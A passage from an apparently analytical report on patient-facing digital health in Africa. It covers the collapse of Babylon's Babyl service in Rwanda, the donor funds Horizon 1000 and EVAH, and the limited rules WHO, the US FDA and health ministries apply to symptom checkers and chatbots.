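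None of this protected the service when its parent company, Babylon, ran out of money. Babylon lost $221 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023 a rescue merger collapsed, and the company told staff it would wind down Babyl, which had 650 employees. The next day Centene, an American health insurer, cancelled most of the contracts that had brought in nearly half of Babylon's US business. Babylon's American arm filed for bankruptcy on 9 August. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* reported that Rwanda's health ministry was in talks to keep the service running, but by September allAfrica reported that it had stopped.

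*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* describes Babyl's closure as a halt "for system redesign" and concludes that problems such as poor integration with health centres contributed. Its interviews ended in January 2023, seven months before the collapse, so participants could explain why people gave up on Babyl but not why it closed. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the closure to the parent company's finances, which fits the dates much better.

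Defenders of Babyl can reply that users still had two or more years of good care, and that most could go back to health centres under the same national insurance. Babyl would have left them worse off only if the centres had cut staff in the meantime or patients had lost the habit of going. This reply is reasonable for Rwanda, which has about 500 health centres, but it would be much weaker in a district where the service was the only source of advice.

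Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, blames foreign ownership and argues that governments should provide such services themselves. Rwanda has moved some way in that direction. The New Times reports that the ministry has launched two AI-powered apps, one of which, e-Buzima, gives public facilities shared patient records. These records would have solved the problem of missing Babyl prescriptions that staff complained about, but they don't replace the telephone doctors.

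A ministry could also protect patients by requiring months of notice and the handover of records in the contract. Chatbots may be easier to rescue than Babyl was, since a ministry can download an open model and run it on its own servers. One such model, DeepSeek R1, outscored Rwandan clinicians on written questions. The ministry would still need to pay for computers, engineers and any nurses who answer urgent messages.

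### Who pays

The two largest recent commitments both focus on tools for clinicians. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that the company and the Gates Foundation would commit $50 million in money, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 a clinic, including the non-cash support. Its examples of how AI could be used are helping health workers with complex guidelines and reducing their paperwork. The announcement notes that many people already use AI to navigate their own care, but it promises no tool for them.

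The next month, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome put $60 million into Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which funds evaluations in poorer countries. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for studies of how a tool works in practice and up to $3 million for studies of its effects on health. It excludes "direct-to-patient or consumer-facing tools" and chatbots that are not part of health workers' routines. Later calls could be broader.

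There is a case for this choice, since a ministry can decide whether its clinics use a decision aid but has little say over whether people open ChatGPT. But ministries do choose whether to put a symptom checker into a national service, as South Africa did with Ada, and EVAH's first call would not fund a study of whether that works. Developers and donors who back single projects, such as IDRC with PROMPTS, provide most of the money for patients' tools. The missing comparison between a chatbot and a drug seller has no obvious funder.

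### What regulators require

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models covers patients who use them to investigate their own symptoms. WHO can't impose rules on developers, but it recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models meant for health care, as resources permit. It also recommends that governments require independent audits, after release, of any model in large-scale use.

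The United States has binding rules for health software, but they have wide gaps. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if its users are health professionals, so a program that diagnoses patients directly can count as a device. But under a 2022 policy, the Food and Drug Administration does not intend to enforce the device rules against programs that take users through a checklist of symptoms, list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician, as a basic symptom checker does. The rules also depend on what the maker says a product is for, so a general chatbot whose maker disclaims any role in diagnosis can largely avoid them.

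Ahmed and Othman want regulators to demand clinical safety tests before release, but this would be hard to enforce in the places that most need it. Milevska-Kostova observes that oversight of consumer chatbots is weakest where control of antibiotics is weakest. In Bangladesh, drug sellers routinely ignore a law requiring a doctor's prescription for antibiotics. A health ministry has more power over services it buys or endorses. Before endorsing a chatbot, it can require a test with real messages in local languages, a published rate of missed emergencies and a plan for what happens to patients if the company closes.
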